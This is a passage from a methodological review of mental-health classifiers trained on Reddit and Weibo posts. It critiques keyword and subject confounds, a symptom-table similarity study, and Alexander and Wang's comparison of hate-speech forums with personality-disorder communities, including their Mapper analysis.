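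Utsa got a very different result from hiding words. The study used 286,994 posts, half from anxiety communities and half from general ones such as r/AskReddit and r/CasualConversation. Words such as "anxiety" appeared in 71.9% of the anxiety posts and 0.7% of the others, yet hiding them lowered the F1 score of 89.3% by less than one percentage point. Utsa concludes that the classifier doesn't rely on keywords, but hiding them couldn't have had much effect, because the classifier used 13 summary measures of each post instead of its individual words. These included length, punctuation, how positive or negative the post was and how often the writer used "I" or "my". Hiding "anxiety" could affect them only indirectly, mostly through the scores for positive and negative language.

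Two measures of first-person pronouns were enough for an F1 of 87.0%. Psychologists have linked frequent use of "I" to the inward focus of anxiety and depression, and Utsa interprets the result that way. The choice of comparison forums could also explain it. People go to r/AskReddit to ask everyone a question, but they go to r/Anxiety to describe their own troubles, which is hard to do without writing "I". Comparing r/Anxiety with r/legaladvice, where people also describe their own troubles, would help separate the two explanations.

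### Labels that depend on the subject

Some datasets define a disorder post by its subject, which makes the test circular. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*, by Hasan and Saquer, describes 144,000 posts for telling "mental disorder" posts from others. The labels come from the communities, and two people checked them on a sample of 1,000 posts. Their instructions were to mark a post as "mental disorder" if it explicitly mentioned mental illness, emotional disturbance or a diagnosis, and as "control" if it was about an unrelated subject such as hobbies, politics or sport.

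Under this rule, a severely depressed person's post about a cycling trip is a control, and a teacher's post about a pupil's diagnosis can count as "mental disorder". The two checkers' labels were almost identical to the dataset's. This is good evidence that people can recognise the subject of a post, though Hasan and Saquer present it as strong evidence that the dataset is reliable. Similarly, the best model's F1 of 99.5% is evidence that the model can recognise the subject.

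Hasan and Saquer also removed everyone who had posted in both the mental health and the control communities. This avoids ambiguous labels, but it excludes the people whose writing would be most useful for separating symptoms from subject matter. If somebody posts in both r/depression and r/sports, researchers can check whether the classifier still finds signs of depression in their posts about football.

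The control posts for training came from the same four forums, including r/politics and r/sports, that Hasan and colleagues used for ordinary posts. All four are far from r/depression in subject and form. About 26% of the control posts contained a link, compared with 3% of the mental health posts, which had three times as many pronouns. For a related dataset with those forums, Hasan and Saquer argue that using several subjects prevents the classifier from relying on subject matter. It does prevent the classifier from learning that every control post is about politics, for example, but the classifier could still rely on differences from r/depression that all four forums share.

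The model also had an F1 of 96% on communities it hadn't trained on. The test counted "mental disorder" as the right answer for posts from r/BPD, r/SocialAnxiety and r/offmychest, but not for posts from r/travel and r/geopolitics. People use r/offmychest to talk about whatever is bothering them, so the result suggests the model had learned to recognise personal distress, or just personal stories.

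*Advancing Mental Disorder Detection* (2025) uses a similar rule. A post goes in the disorder group if the writer describes personal struggles with a condition or emotional distress, and in the control group if it is mainly information, opinion or casual conversation.

A classifier can also fail because its training data had no control posts. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* describes a program trained to identify symptoms using only sentences that contained one. Its macro-F1 was about 0.9 on similar sentences, but on ordinary tweets it assigned symptoms to sports banter with high confidence.

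### Comparing the communities with a table of symptoms

Zhu and colleagues asked whether communities whose disorders have similar symptoms also have similar embeddings. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares two sets of distances between the same items. For each of the 378 pairs of the 28 communities in the Reddit Mental Health Dataset, they compared the cosine distance between the communities' average embeddings with the distance between their symptoms, according to a table they drew up as an expert reference.

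The table has 14 symptoms, including low mood, worry, poor sleep, fatigue, intrusive memories of trauma and risk of suicide. A community gets a 1 for a symptom if its description or rules mention the symptom, if the symptom is among the DSM-5 criteria for the community's disorder, or if it is a defining feature in a research framework from the US National Institute of Mental Health. Otherwise it gets a 0. Two annotators, one with a background in computational linguistics and one in clinical psychology, separately filled in all 392 cells. They agreed on 94%, and a third person settled the rest. The eleven communities unrelated to mental health got 0 for every symptom.

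The distance between two communities is 1 minus the number of symptoms they share divided by the number that either has. This is called the Jaccard distance. These examples come from the finished table:

| Pair | Symptoms shared | Symptoms in either | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/addiction and r/alcoholism | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| r/adhd and r/anxiety | 4 | 5 | 0.20 |
| r/schizophrenia and r/depression | 7 | 9 | 0.22 |
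| r/adhd and r/ptsd | 4 | 9 | 0.56 |
| r/adhd and r/autism | 0 | 5 | 1 |

The last step is to rank the pairs from closest to farthest in each set and compare the two rankings. Zhu and colleagues used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With n pairs, and d as the difference between a pair's two ranks, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

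Suppose four pairs rank 1, 2, 3, 4 by symptoms and 1, 3, 2, 4 by embeddings. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 60, or 0.8. To check whether a result could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the communities' names many times and recalculated the correlation each time.

They did this for two sizes of the Qwen3 embedding model, before and after fine-tuning it to sort posts by community.

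| Communities compared | Smaller model, before | Smaller model, after | Larger model, before | Larger model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mental health communities | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| All 28 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| All 28, controlling for whether a community is about mental health | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All 28, controlling for topic | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

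The figures for all 28 communities are higher partly because the test is easier. The symptom distances have a correlation of 0.71 with a much cruder set of distances, based only on whether two communities belong to the same group, mental health or other. A model that could only tell communities like r/ptsd from ones like r/jokes would therefore do well. Zhu and colleagues treat the results for the 17 mental health communities as their main ones because that shortcut doesn't exist there.

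The last two rows use partial correlation, which estimates how well two rankings would still match without what both have in common with a third. If a is the correlation between the embeddings and the symptoms, and b and c are their correlations with the third ranking, the partial correlation is:

(a − bc) ÷ √[(1 − b²)(1 − c²)]

For example, if a is 0.7 and b and c are both 0.6, the result is 0.34 ÷ 0.64, or 0.53. For the topic control, a separate program sorted the words in the posts into topics, and the third ranking was based on how much each community's mix of topics differed from the others'. Controlling for emotional tone and writing style lowered the correlation much less than controlling for topic.

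This match is the strongest evidence that embeddings capture something about symptoms. Drug names can help a classifier score well, but they wouldn't obviously put 136 pairs of communities in the right order. The match existed before the model was trained on these communities, and fine-tuning improved it even though the training labels were only community names, with no information about symptoms.

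However, a community could get a 1 for a symptom because its own description mentions it, so the table partly records what each forum is about. The table also has no column for hallucinations, delusions, mania or hyperactivity. As a result, r/schizophrenia is very close to r/depression in the table, and a good match with the table can't show that a model has captured what is distinctive about schizophrenia.

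The topic control is also hard to interpret. Zhu and colleagues ran it only on all 28 communities, so some of the remaining 0.42 to 0.49 may come from the easy split between mental health communities and the rest. But symptoms are much of what people discuss in a disorder community, so removing topic probably removes some of the effect of symptoms. Running the control on the 17 mental health communities would fix the first problem but not the second.

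Zhu and colleagues call the match a "partial structural correspondence" and don't claim to have recovered a clinical classification of disorders. They note that a table of ones and zeros can't represent how severe a symptom is, how it changes, or that many people have more than one disorder. The communities are self-organised, and nobody has verified their members' diagnoses. The study also covers only one family of models and one dataset.

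### Controls that would separate the explanations

Studying the same people outside the disorder community is a good way to separate symptoms from forum habits. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *MATCHA*, using Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. They collected posts from communities for seven disorders and from the members' own pages, where people write about anything. Their classifiers distinguished members from a control group with an average macro-F1 of 0.953 on the community posts and 0.842 on the posts from members' own pages. Only 4.6% of the posts from members' own pages had an explicit clue, such as the name of a disorder, and hiding these clues lowered the score by just 0.009.

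Users who had disclosed depression also wrote differently from the control group in their everyday posts, but the difference was smaller than in the community. Their share of negative-emotion words was 2.5 percentage points higher than the control group's when they posted in the community, and 1.1 points higher on their own pages.

The patterns that carry over may not be symptoms. The control group was made up of people who had used everyday words such as "breakfast" or "hot pot", and they may differ from community members in age, interests or family life. Words about family were more common in the ADHD community than in any of the others, probably because many of the writers were parents of children with ADHD. A classifier could identify those parents from their everyday posts without detecting ADHD in anyone. Jin and colleagues say that their test predicts group membership, not a diagnosis.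 Ernala and colleagues, whose work Ma and colleagues cite, found that models trained on similar proxies did poorly on clinically diagnosed patients.

Jin and colleagues also compared four of the disorders on Weibo and Twitter. The Weibo depression group's word use was more like that of the other Weibo groups than that of the Twitter depression group. Language and website seem to have mattered more than the disorder, although their effects can't be separated from each other or from differences in how the researchers found the users.

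Comparing posts on the same topic, such as losing a job, by people with and without depression would control for subject matter. Mankarious, Zirikly and colleagues (2025) partly controlled for it in *MindSET*. They found Reddit users who said they had a diagnosis, removed those users' posts about mental health, and compared the rest with posts by people who wrote about as often. The best F1 scores were between 85% and 89% for seven conditions. The original scores on an earlier dataset, built in much the same way, were 44% to 57%.

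The higher scores may reflect better data and models, but the groups still differed in ways that had nothing to do with illness. The team matched the groups on number of posts but not on subject. The control group's posts averaged 51 words and the diagnosed users' posts 75 to 79, so length alone would have helped a classifier tell them apart. The team also excluded from the control group anyone who had ever mentioned mental health, and people who mention it may differ from other users in what else they write about.

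The simplest control is a classifier that uses only word counts. In *MindSET*, the best scores came from XGBoost using word counts, while BERT, a fine-tuned language model, scored 75% to 80%. Boulila and colleagues' language models beat word counts by 0.096 overall, but the gap varied a lot by label, with 0.02 for suicidal ideation and 0.18 for depression. The depression posts are therefore the best place to look for anything subtler than vocabulary that those models may have learned.

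## Do hate-speech communities resemble communities for personality disorders?

Separating symptoms from subject matter is even harder when a classifier sorts writing from communities unrelated to mental health. Alexander and Wang did this in a study of hate speech published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July 2025, two years after a preprint. Their classifier labeled half of the hate-speech texts with a Cluster B personality disorder. The DSM-5 lists four disorders in Cluster B: antisocial (a lasting disregard for other people's rights), borderline (unstable moods, relationships and self-image), histrionic (constant attention-seeking) and narcissistic (grandiosity, a need for admiration and little empathy). The study covered all except histrionic.

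### The Dark Triad

The "Dark Triad" is a set of three personality traits: narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cynical willingness to manipulate people) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsive behaviour). Psychologists usually measure the traits with questionnaires, and a high score isn't a diagnosis. Alexander and Wang cite one study of the traits and deviant behaviour on social networking sites, and another of the traits and belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories. They also cite evidence that people with these traits tend to have features of Cluster B disorders, though they note that the traits and the disorders aren't identical. Hate speech arguably involves a lack of empathy, so they thought it might be connected with the disorders too.

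Hate speech may not correlate with Cluster B disorders even if both correlate with the Dark Triad. If both of those correlations were 0.5, for example, the correlation between hate speech and the disorders could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The earlier research is a reason to look for a connection, but it doesn't show that one exists.

### The 54 communities

The researchers chose 54 subreddits and put them in four groups. A pooled text here is one batch of posts joined together.

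| Group | Communities | Pooled texts | Reason for inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric disorders | 34 | 866 | Described themselves as being about a disorder |
| Hate speech | 9 | 218 | Earlier research, or a ban or quarantine by Reddit |
| Misinformation | 5 | 65 | Earlier research, or a ban or quarantine by Reddit |
| Control | 6 | 55 | Fitted none of the other groups |

A quarantine puts a warning in front of a community without closing it. The researchers also read posts from the disorder communities to check that each community was about its disorder. When a community spread both hate speech and misinformation, they used their own judgment to choose the main theme.

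They took the title and text of 1,000 posts from each community in a public archive of Reddit, working backwards from 15 September 2022 regardless of how popular each post was. In a busy forum, 1,000 posts cover only a short period. At the rate Sun and colleagues recorded in r/OCD (132 posts in a day), they would cover about a week.

Reddit had already banned some of the other forums, so their posts are older. According to news reports, it banned r/Incels in November 2017 and r/greatawakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, in September 2018. The classifier compared posts from 2018 or earlier with disorder posts mostly from around 2022. Slang and topics change over several years, and the study can't show whether this affected the labels.

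### Single posts and pooled texts

The researchers computed two kinds of embedding with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002. For the first, they embedded 50 single posts from each of 24 communities (18 disorder communities and the six controls), which gave 1,200 embeddings. For the second, they joined each community's posts into long texts and embedded each text once, to dilute individual writers' habits and make what the members have in common stand out.

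The model accepts just under 8,192 tokens at a time, or roughly 6,000 English words. When a batch was full, the researchers started another, so communities with longer posts got more batches. The 1,000 posts from r/Chodi, a forum that Reddit banned in 2022, filled four batches of about 250 posts each, while the 1,000 posts from r/TheRedPill, a men's forum that researchers have cited for misogyny, filled 124 batches of about eight.

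An average over eight posts reflects individual habits much more than an average over 250 does. The researchers also counted batches, so r/TheRedPill had 31 times as much influence on the percentages as r/Chodi, only because its members write longer posts.

### Four classification tasks

The classifier was a logistic regression model with 18 possible labels, 17 for psychiatric conditions (counting suicidality as one) and one for control. The researchers trained and tested it in four ways.

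| Task | Training texts | Test texts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single posts, disorder and control | Pooled texts, disorder and control | 86% correct |
| 2 | Pooled texts, disorder and control | Single posts, disorder and control | 45% correct |
| 3 | Single posts, disorder and control | Pooled texts, hate speech | 80% labelled as a disorder |
| 4 | Single posts, disorder and control | Pooled texts, misinformation | 26% labelled as a disorder |

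Tasks 1 and 2 were trials to find the better design. The 86% score in task 1 is good, because always choosing the most common label would have been right only 12% of the time. A pooled text contains many posts, so a few odd ones matter little. A single post, however, may be one line about almost anything.

In task 2, the classifier labelled about 490 of the 1,200 posts "substance use disorder", and only 49 of those labels were correct. Alexander and Wang suggest that the classifier overused this label because it had the most training texts, 111. They therefore trained on single posts in tasks 3 and 4. This gave the advantage to the control label, which had 300 of the 1,200 training posts, compared with 50 for most disorders and 100 for schizophrenia.

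The researchers call all four tasks "zero-shot" classification. The term usually means sorting texts into categories for which a model had no training examples, often using a description of each category. For instance, a program can label a post as hate speech if the post's embedding is close to the embedding of the words "hate speech". The model had no training examples of that category, but the category is still one of the possible answers.

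In tasks 3 and 4, the classifier was trained without examples of hate speech or misinformation, and neither was a possible answer, so it had to give each text one of the 18 labels even if none fitted. Tasks 1 and 2 aren't zero-shot in the usual sense, since the same labels appear in training and testing. Alexander and Wang's preprint used the term more loosely, for any model trained on one dataset and tested on another with different labels.

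### How the classifier labelled the texts

| Label | Hate-speech texts | Misinformation texts |
|---|---|---|
| Narcissistic personality disorder | 85 (39%) | 1 (2%) |
| Schizoid personality disorder | 53 (24%) | 0 |
| Control | 44 (20%) | 48 (74%) |
| Borderline personality disorder | 15 (7%) | 0 |
| Antisocial personality disorder | 8 (4%) | 0 |
| Complex post-traumatic stress disorder | 5 (2%) | 0 |
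| Anxiety disorders | 1 (0.5%) | 9 (14%) |
| Other disorders | 7 (3%) | 7 (11%) |
| Total | 218 | 65 |

Schizoid personality disorder involves detachment from other people and a narrow range of emotional expression. It isn't a Cluster B disorder and is different from schizophrenia. Complex post-traumatic stress disorder (CPTSD) follows prolonged or repeated trauma, and psychiatrists disagree about whether it should be a separate diagnosis.

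The preprint's percentages were slightly different and imply a total of 206 hate-speech texts, although its list of communities adds up to 218. The counts for control and schizoid are the same in both versions. Of the 12 texts that account for the difference, 11 have Cluster B labels in the published version. The published version doesn't explain the change.

The classifier assigned a disorder label to 80% of the hate-speech texts, but that figure means little on its own. Disorder communities supplied 900 of the 1,200 training posts, so a program that ignored the texts and assigned labels in proportion to the training data would have given a disorder label to about 75% of them.

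The concentration on particular labels is more informative. The classifier gave the narcissistic label to 39% of the hate-speech texts, though only 4% of the training posts had it, so something in those texts did resemble the posts with that label. The misinformation texts also differed from the training proportions, with 74% getting the control label, compared with 25% of the training posts.

### One forum supplied most of the hate-speech texts

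r/TheRedPill supplied 124 of the 218 hate-speech texts, or 57%. Another 75 came from r/TruFemcels, r/MensRights, r/MGTOW, r/Incels and r/Gender_Critical. These six forums, all about gender and relationships, therefore supplied 199 texts, or 91%. Only 19 came from the other three, which are r/KotakuInAction, r/CringeAnarchy and r/Chodi. The study is mostly about resentment between men and women, and it can't reveal much about racist or religious hate speech.

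The results table combines all nine forums, so it doesn't show which forums' texts were labelled narcissistic. At least 66 of the 85 narcissistic labels must have gone to the six gender forums, because the other three had only 19 texts between them. r/TheRedPill could have received anywhere from none to all 85, since the other eight forums had 94 texts. Separate results for each forum would show whether the resemblance is general to hate speech or specific to one men's forum. The 124 texts from r/TheRedPill also come from one community in one period, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence, and the sample size for a claim about hate-speech communities is nine.

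The narcissistic label also has a narrow basis, because all 50 of its training posts came from r/narcissism. The schizoid label likewise depends on 50 posts from r/Schizoid. There is some evidence that the narcissistic label applies beyond its training posts. The classifier correctly labeled at least 23 of 25 pooled texts from r/NPD, a second forum about the disorder that supplied no training posts.

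### What the control communities leave out

The six control forums were r/Teenagers, r/ShowerThoughts, r/apple, r/ApplyingToCollege, r/Agriculture and r/askscience. People in r/Teenagers may well write about relationships and grievances, but none of the six forums is devoted to either. A long post about who has the power in a relationship resembles few posts in r/apple. r/narcissism probably has more posts like it, because people there describe how they treat their partners and how they want others to see them. The classifier could label such a post "narcissistic" because of its subject.

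Task 1 can't rule this out. The classifier labelled all 55 control texts correctly, but it had trained on posts from all six control forums. The researchers never tested it on an ordinary forum outside the training data, such as one for dating advice, divorce or political debate. If it also labelled a peaceful dating forum "narcissistic", hate wouldn't explain the match. The misinformation forums come closest to such a test, and most of their texts got the control label. But three of those five forums were about COVID-19 or vaccines, and their posts may have been closer to r/askscience than to any disorder forum.

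The 86% accuracy may also depend on clues that the hate-speech texts rarely contain. Alexander and Wang don't describe removing disorder names or medicines from the posts, so a pooled text from r/adhdwomen is likely to mention ADHD many times. A text from r/MensRights probably won't name any disorder as often, so the classifier has to label it from other features. Its accuracy on disorder forums therefore doesn't show how well it works with those features alone.

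### How the Mapper algorithm draws a map

The researchers also mapped the pooled texts with topological data analysis, a family of methods for describing the shape of a dataset, such as whether it falls into separate pieces or forms loops. Their method, Mapper, produces a graph, a set of dots with lines between some of them. *Mapper Interactive* (Rathore, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes the program they used, with the example of points on the outline of a snowman. Mapper cuts the outline into overlapping horizontal slices. The lowest slice contains one cluster of points, the snowman's base, and the next contains two, its left and right sides. Representing each cluster as a dot and linking clusters that share points gives a simplified drawing of the whole figure.

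For the Reddit texts, the algorithm worked in four steps:

1. **Position.** A filter function reduces each embedding to a few numbers. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation. A text's positions along these two directions were its two numbers.
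2. **Cover.** Mapper divides the positions into overlapping sections. With 10 intervals along each direction and 50% overlap between neighbouring intervals, this gave 100 overlapping rectangles. Most texts fall into about four of them.
3. **Clustering.** Within each rectangle, a program called DBSCAN groups texts by their full embeddings. It treats two texts as neighbours if they are no more than 0.5 apart, and the researchers let as few as two texts form a cluster. It leaves out any text with no neighbours in the rectangle.
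4. **Graph.** Each cluster becomes a dot, called a node. A line joins two nodes if they have at least one text in common.

OpenAI's embeddings all have a length of 1, so the squared straight-line distance between two of them is 2 × (1 − cosine similarity), and a distance of 0.5 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.875. But texts in the same cluster can be much less similar than that, because DBSCAN links neighbours in chains. If text A is a neighbour of text B, and B is a neighbour of C, all three go into one cluster even if A and C are far apart.

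On the resulting map, all the disorder texts were connected, directly or through other nodes. This region was directly connected to one containing all the hate-speech texts and almost all the misinformation texts. Nearly all the control texts were separate from both regions. The disorder communities closest to the hate-speech region were those for narcissistic and schizoid personality disorder, followed by the other Cluster B disorders and CPTSD. Alexander and Wang interpret the map as a spectrum, in which disorder communities closer to the hate-speech region are more similar to hate speech.

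### How the settings can make or break a link

The settings partly determine which texts are connected. Suppose three texts have positions on a single scale from 0 to 10, with a hate-speech text at 3.5, a text from a third forum at 4.6 and a narcissism text at 6.5. In the full embeddings, the text from the third forum is 0.45 from the hate-speech text and 0.48 from the narcissism text. The intervals overlap by 50%.

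| Intervals | Distance limit | Clusters | Hate-speech and narcissism texts connected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | Hate speech + third; third + narcissism | Yes |
| 4 | 0.46 | Hate speech + third | No |
| 9 | 0.50 | Hate speech + third | No |

In the first row, the third text belongs to both clusters, so a line joins them. Using a slightly stricter distance limit or more intervals removes the line. In both cases, the narcissism text disappears from the map because it has no neighbour in any of its sections.

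Chazal and Michel (2021), in *An Introduction to Topological Data Analysis*, which the hate-speech study cites, warn that small changes to the size and overlap of Mapper's intervals can greatly change the result. They say the usual remedy is to try a range of settings and keep the most informative. Sen, Singh and Tiwari (2026), in *A Three Axis Evaluation Framework for Mapper Algorithms*, tested Mapper on a rolled-up sheet with a hole in it and counted the loops in the graph. With 8 or 15 intervals the graph had one loop, which they treat as correct, but with 25 it had 11. On images of handwritten digits, standard Mapper produced 12 separate pieces, while a variant called Ball Mapper produced one connected graph.

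Overlap matters as much as the number of intervals. According to *MOUNTAINEER* (2024), high overlap can connect too many nodes, while low overlap or many intervals can leave the graph loosely connected. *Deconstructing the Mapper algorithm to extract richer topological and temporal features* illustrates this with a simulated dataset at overlaps of 50%, 70% and 90%, and warns that different settings can produce qualitatively different graphs.

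Alexander and Wang report only one group of settings and don't mention trying others. Ten intervals and 50% overlap are the defaults in KeplerMapper, a different Mapper program (*Source code for kmapper.cover*), and 0.5 is the default distance for DBSCAN in the widely used library scikit-learn. They may have had reasons for choosing these values, but they give none in the paper. Trying others would have been easy, because Rathore and colleagues designed their program to redraw the graph as the user changes the settings.

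The settings can't fully explain the map, because the same settings left nearly all the control texts unconnected. But the six control forums cover unrelated subjects such as farming and university applications, which can explain their isolation. The 34 disorder forums all discuss people's states of mind, so they would probably connect with one another even if nobody in them was ill.

It is also hard to measure how close two regions of the map are. Rathore and colleagues' program uses a force-directed layout, which generally pulls linked nodes together and pushes others apart. The distances on the screen have no definite meaning, unlike the lines between nodes. The researchers could have counted the lines on the shortest path from each disorder's nodes to the hate-speech region, but they judged the distances by looking at the map.

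### Do the errors follow real overlaps between disorders?

Alexander and Wang defend their use of disorder communities as proxies partly by pointing to the classifier's mistakes in task 1, many of which involved disorders that often occur in the same person (comorbidity). The classifier mislabelled texts from depression forums as ADHD, bipolar disorder, anxiety or suicidality, and texts from r/CPTSD as PTSD or borderline personality disorder.

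These mistakes are certainly not random, but forums for related disorders also discuss related subjects, so the same mistakes would occur if the classifier responded only to subject matter. Some errors also don't follow the pattern. The paper's text describes the classifier as mislabelling schizophrenia texts as bipolar disorder or schizotypal personality disorder (a disorder of odd beliefs and discomfort with close relationships), but its results table shows that the classifier labelled all 37 schizophrenia texts correctly and mislabelled about 63 other texts as schizophrenia.

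The 63 texts wrongly labelled as schizophrenia are nearly half of the task's roughly 130 errors. The classifier mislabelled only about 36 texts from the bipolar and schizotypal forums, so at least 27 of the wrong schizophrenia labels went to texts from forums about other conditions. Comorbidity doesn't obviously explain those. The schizophrenia label had twice as many training posts as any other disorder, which may have led the classifier to use it too often, as the researchers suggest happened with substance use in task 2.

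They also consider a "sink" problem known from fake-image detection, in which a program learns only certain signs of a fake and misses fakes without them. They argue that the risk is lower for their classifier because it chooses among many labels instead of two. Having many labels doesn't prevent a similar problem, as the substance use label in task 2 and the schizophrenia label in task 1 were both wrongly assigned to many texts.

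In task 1, the classifier rarely gave the narcissistic and schizoid labels to texts from other disorder forums, with precision of 0.96 and 0.95 respectively. This counts in the study's favour, but it doesn't show how often the classifier would give those labels to writing from ordinary forums that it hadn't trained on.

### Does the map confirm the classifier?

The classifier most often gave hate speech the labels of the communities nearest to the hate-speech region on the map. Alexander and Wang treat this agreement between the map and the classifier as support for both.

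But the two methods aren't independent, since both use the same model's embeddings of posts from the same forums. If hate-speech forums and r/narcissism have similar embeddings because both discuss power in relationships, that similarity will appear in both the classifier's results and the map. Agreement between the methods makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of the logistic regression, but it doesn't help identify what the forums have in common.

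The methods also gave different results for misinformation. On the map, all but a few of the misinformation texts were in the region connected to hate speech and the disorders, but the classifier labelled 74% of the misinformation texts control. The researchers explain that some nodes in the region contain control texts, and that the few misinformation texts outside it had no connection to the disorders. That may account for some of the 48 control labels, but probably not most of them.

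The study also concludes from the map that all 34 communities very likely represent some psychiatric disorder, because every disorder text was connected to the disorder region. Every hate-speech text was connected to that region too, so by the same reasoning r/KotakuInAction, a forum about video games, would also have to represent a psychiatric disorder.

### Did the test texts contain training posts?

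The 50 single posts from each community were also among the 1,000 posts in its pooled texts, so task 1 had some leakage.

Alexander and Wang acknowledge that their training and test data overlapped, but argue that it made little difference. In task 2, every test post was also inside a pooled training text, yet accuracy was only 45%. In task 1, only about 5% of the posts in the test texts had been in the training data, and accuracy was 86%. If the overlap had helped much, they would have expected higher accuracy in task 2 than in task 1.

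This shows that overlap doesn't guarantee a high score, but it doesn't measure how much overlap raised the score in task 1. A single post is a small part of a pooled text, so a model trained on the pooled text may retain little information about that post.

The study's tables contain better evidence for the researchers' view. The training data included no posts from 16 of the 34 disorder communities, which supplied 402 of the 921 test texts. The classifier correctly labelled every text from the ADHD, borderline and eating disorder forums, including 96 from forums with no training posts. The overlap between training and test data therefore can't be the main reason for the high accuracy. It also can't have directly affected the labels for hate speech, because the training data contained no hate-speech posts.

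### The schizoid result

The researchers were surprised that schizoid personality disorder was the second most common label, because hate speech seems to need strong emotion and a sense of belonging to a group, and neither fits a disorder of detachment. They suggest that some people with antisocial personality disorder may have mistaken their lack of empathy for a lack of interest in others, and so joined r/Schizoid. On the map, the texts from r/Schizoid covered the whole area occupied by texts from r/aspd, the forum for antisocial personality disorder, and extended beyond it.

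They also give evidence against this explanation. The schizoid region was next to the schizotypal one, and psychiatrists put those two disorders in the same group, Cluster A. This suggests that r/Schizoid may be a community for schizoid personality disorder, as its name implies. They conclude that only writing by people with confirmed diagnoses could settle the question.

A simpler possibility is that the forums share subject matter. People in r/Schizoid probably write a lot about living without close relationships, and so do people in some of the hate-speech forums, such as r/MGTOW ("men going their own way") and r/Incels (short for "involuntarily celibate"). But r/MGTOW, r/Incels and r/TruFemcels supplied only 44 texts in total, so at least nine of the 53 texts labelled schizoid came from other forums. Separate results for each forum would help to test this idea too.

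The researchers interpreted expected and unexpected results differently. Dark Triad research had led them to expect a match between hate speech and narcissism, and when the classifier found one, they accepted r/narcissism as a reasonable proxy for the disorder. When it matched hate speech to a disorder they hadn't expected, they questioned whether that forum's members had the disorder, a doubt that applies equally to r/narcissism.

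### What happened when the researchers removed labels

To see which other disorders were close to hate speech, the researchers retrained the classifier without the narcissistic and schizoid communities. Some hate-speech texts were then classified as control, but many were classified as CPTSD, borderline or antisocial personality disorder. When the researchers also removed CPTSD, the hate-speech texts that had been classified as CPTSD moved to borderline and antisocial, and none moved to PTSD. They concluded that five disorder communities, rather than two, are substantially similar to hate speech.

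When the best-matching label is removed, the classifier picks the next best, however poor the match. If the researchers had kept removing labels, it would eventually have had to choose between control and something like obsessive-compulsive disorder. The texts that moved to control are the most useful part of this test, because the classifier gave them a disorder label only when a particular forum was among the options.

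Alexander and Wang also relate the result to the debate about CPTSD. Because the hate-speech texts moved from CPTSD to borderline personality disorder but not to PTSD, they suggest that CPTSD is distinct from PTSD but not from Cluster B disorders. They note that a proper comparison would need more communities, since they had only one each for PTSD and CPTSD. Hate speech is also an odd choice of data for this question, because the comparison depends on which disorder's forum it most resembles, not on the symptoms of people with either diagnosis.

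### What the similarity does and doesn't support

Alexander and Wang state that their results do not indicate that people with psychiatric disorders are inclined to hate speech or are a substantial source of it. In the preprint, they wrote less firmly that the results "do not necessarily indicate" that people with disorders will engage in it. In both versions, they describe the lack of confirmed diagnoses as the study's greatest limitation. They also leave open whether people with disorders are more vulnerable to hate speech or whether hate-speech communities develop similar ways of writing over time.

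Despite these objections, there is still a similarity between the communities' text. Pooled writing from nine forums, mostly from r/TheRedPill, was often closer to posts from r/narcissism or r/Schizoid than to posts from the other disorder forums or from six forums on unrelated subjects. This similarity may reflect what people were writing about as well as how they wrote. The paper calls it a similarity of "speech patterns", which suggests a way of speaking that comes from a personality, but it also describes embeddings as an approximation of a text's meaning, and a large part of that meaning is the text's subject.

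Some of the researchers' statements go further than that. The paper's conclusion calls the results "confirmation" that Cluster B disorders are related to hate speech in the same way as the Dark Triad traits, although the study did not measure anyone's personality. In the journal's news release, posted on Scimex as *Hate speech and psychiatric disorder communities share similar speech patterns on Reddit*, Alexander says that people who engage in hate speech tend to have speech patterns similar to those of people with Cluster B disorders. The study compared communities rather than individual people. Press coverage was often closer to the data, as in Dolan's (2025) headline, *Online hate speech mirrors language in Cluster B personality disorder forums*.

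Alexander also says in the release that most people who believe or spread misinformation are "actually quite healthy from a psychiatric standpoint". The study's evidence is that 48 of 65 texts most resembled six control forums, but neither that resemblance nor a narcissistic label shows whether a writer is mentally healthy or ill. He also suggests that hate-speech communities may make their members less empathetic over time, which is plausible but, as he says, needs further study. Testing it would mean following the same people for months or years, whereas this study compared one set of posts from each forum.

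The researchers propose approaching hate speech as though it were a psychiatric disorder, for example by using elements of therapy in messages that counter it. They acknowledge that Cluster B disorders have been hard to treat, but point to dialectical behaviour therapy, which teaches people to manage intense emotions and has had success with borderline personality disorder. They expect hate speech to be easier to change than a personality disorder.

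Similar texts can have different causes, though, and a treatment works on causes. Someone may write bitterly about relationships because of a personality disorder, a recent divorce or the habits of a forum, and a message that helps in one case may do nothing in another. The proposal also relies on the success of a therapy for borderline personality disorder, a label the classifier gave to only 15 of the 218 hate-speech texts. The study didn't test any messages, so the idea needs a trial that compares therapy-based replies with ordinary ones and measures whether people post less hate speech afterwards.

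## Does a community label say anything about one person's health?

Alexander and Wang concluded that only writing by people with confirmed diagnoses could settle whether r/Schizoid is a good stand-in for schizoid personality disorder. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, had already run such a test for schizophrenia. They trained classifiers on three common proxy labels, then tested them on patients from psychiatric clinics. All three classifiers did well on data like their training data but no better than guessing on the patients.

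### Who gets the wrong label

Chancellor and De Choudhury sorted the 75 studies in their review by how the researchers decided that someone had a disorder. The table lists five of the methods, along with who each tends to wrongly include and who it tends to miss. Many studies used more than one method, so they can appear in several rows.

| Method | Studies | Wrongly counts | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
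| People judge the posts | 27 | Healthy people who write dramatically | Patients who post about other things |
| Posting in a disorder community, or following an account or hashtag | 25 | Relatives, clinicians, campaigners, the self-diagnosed, the curious | Patients who only read, or never visit |
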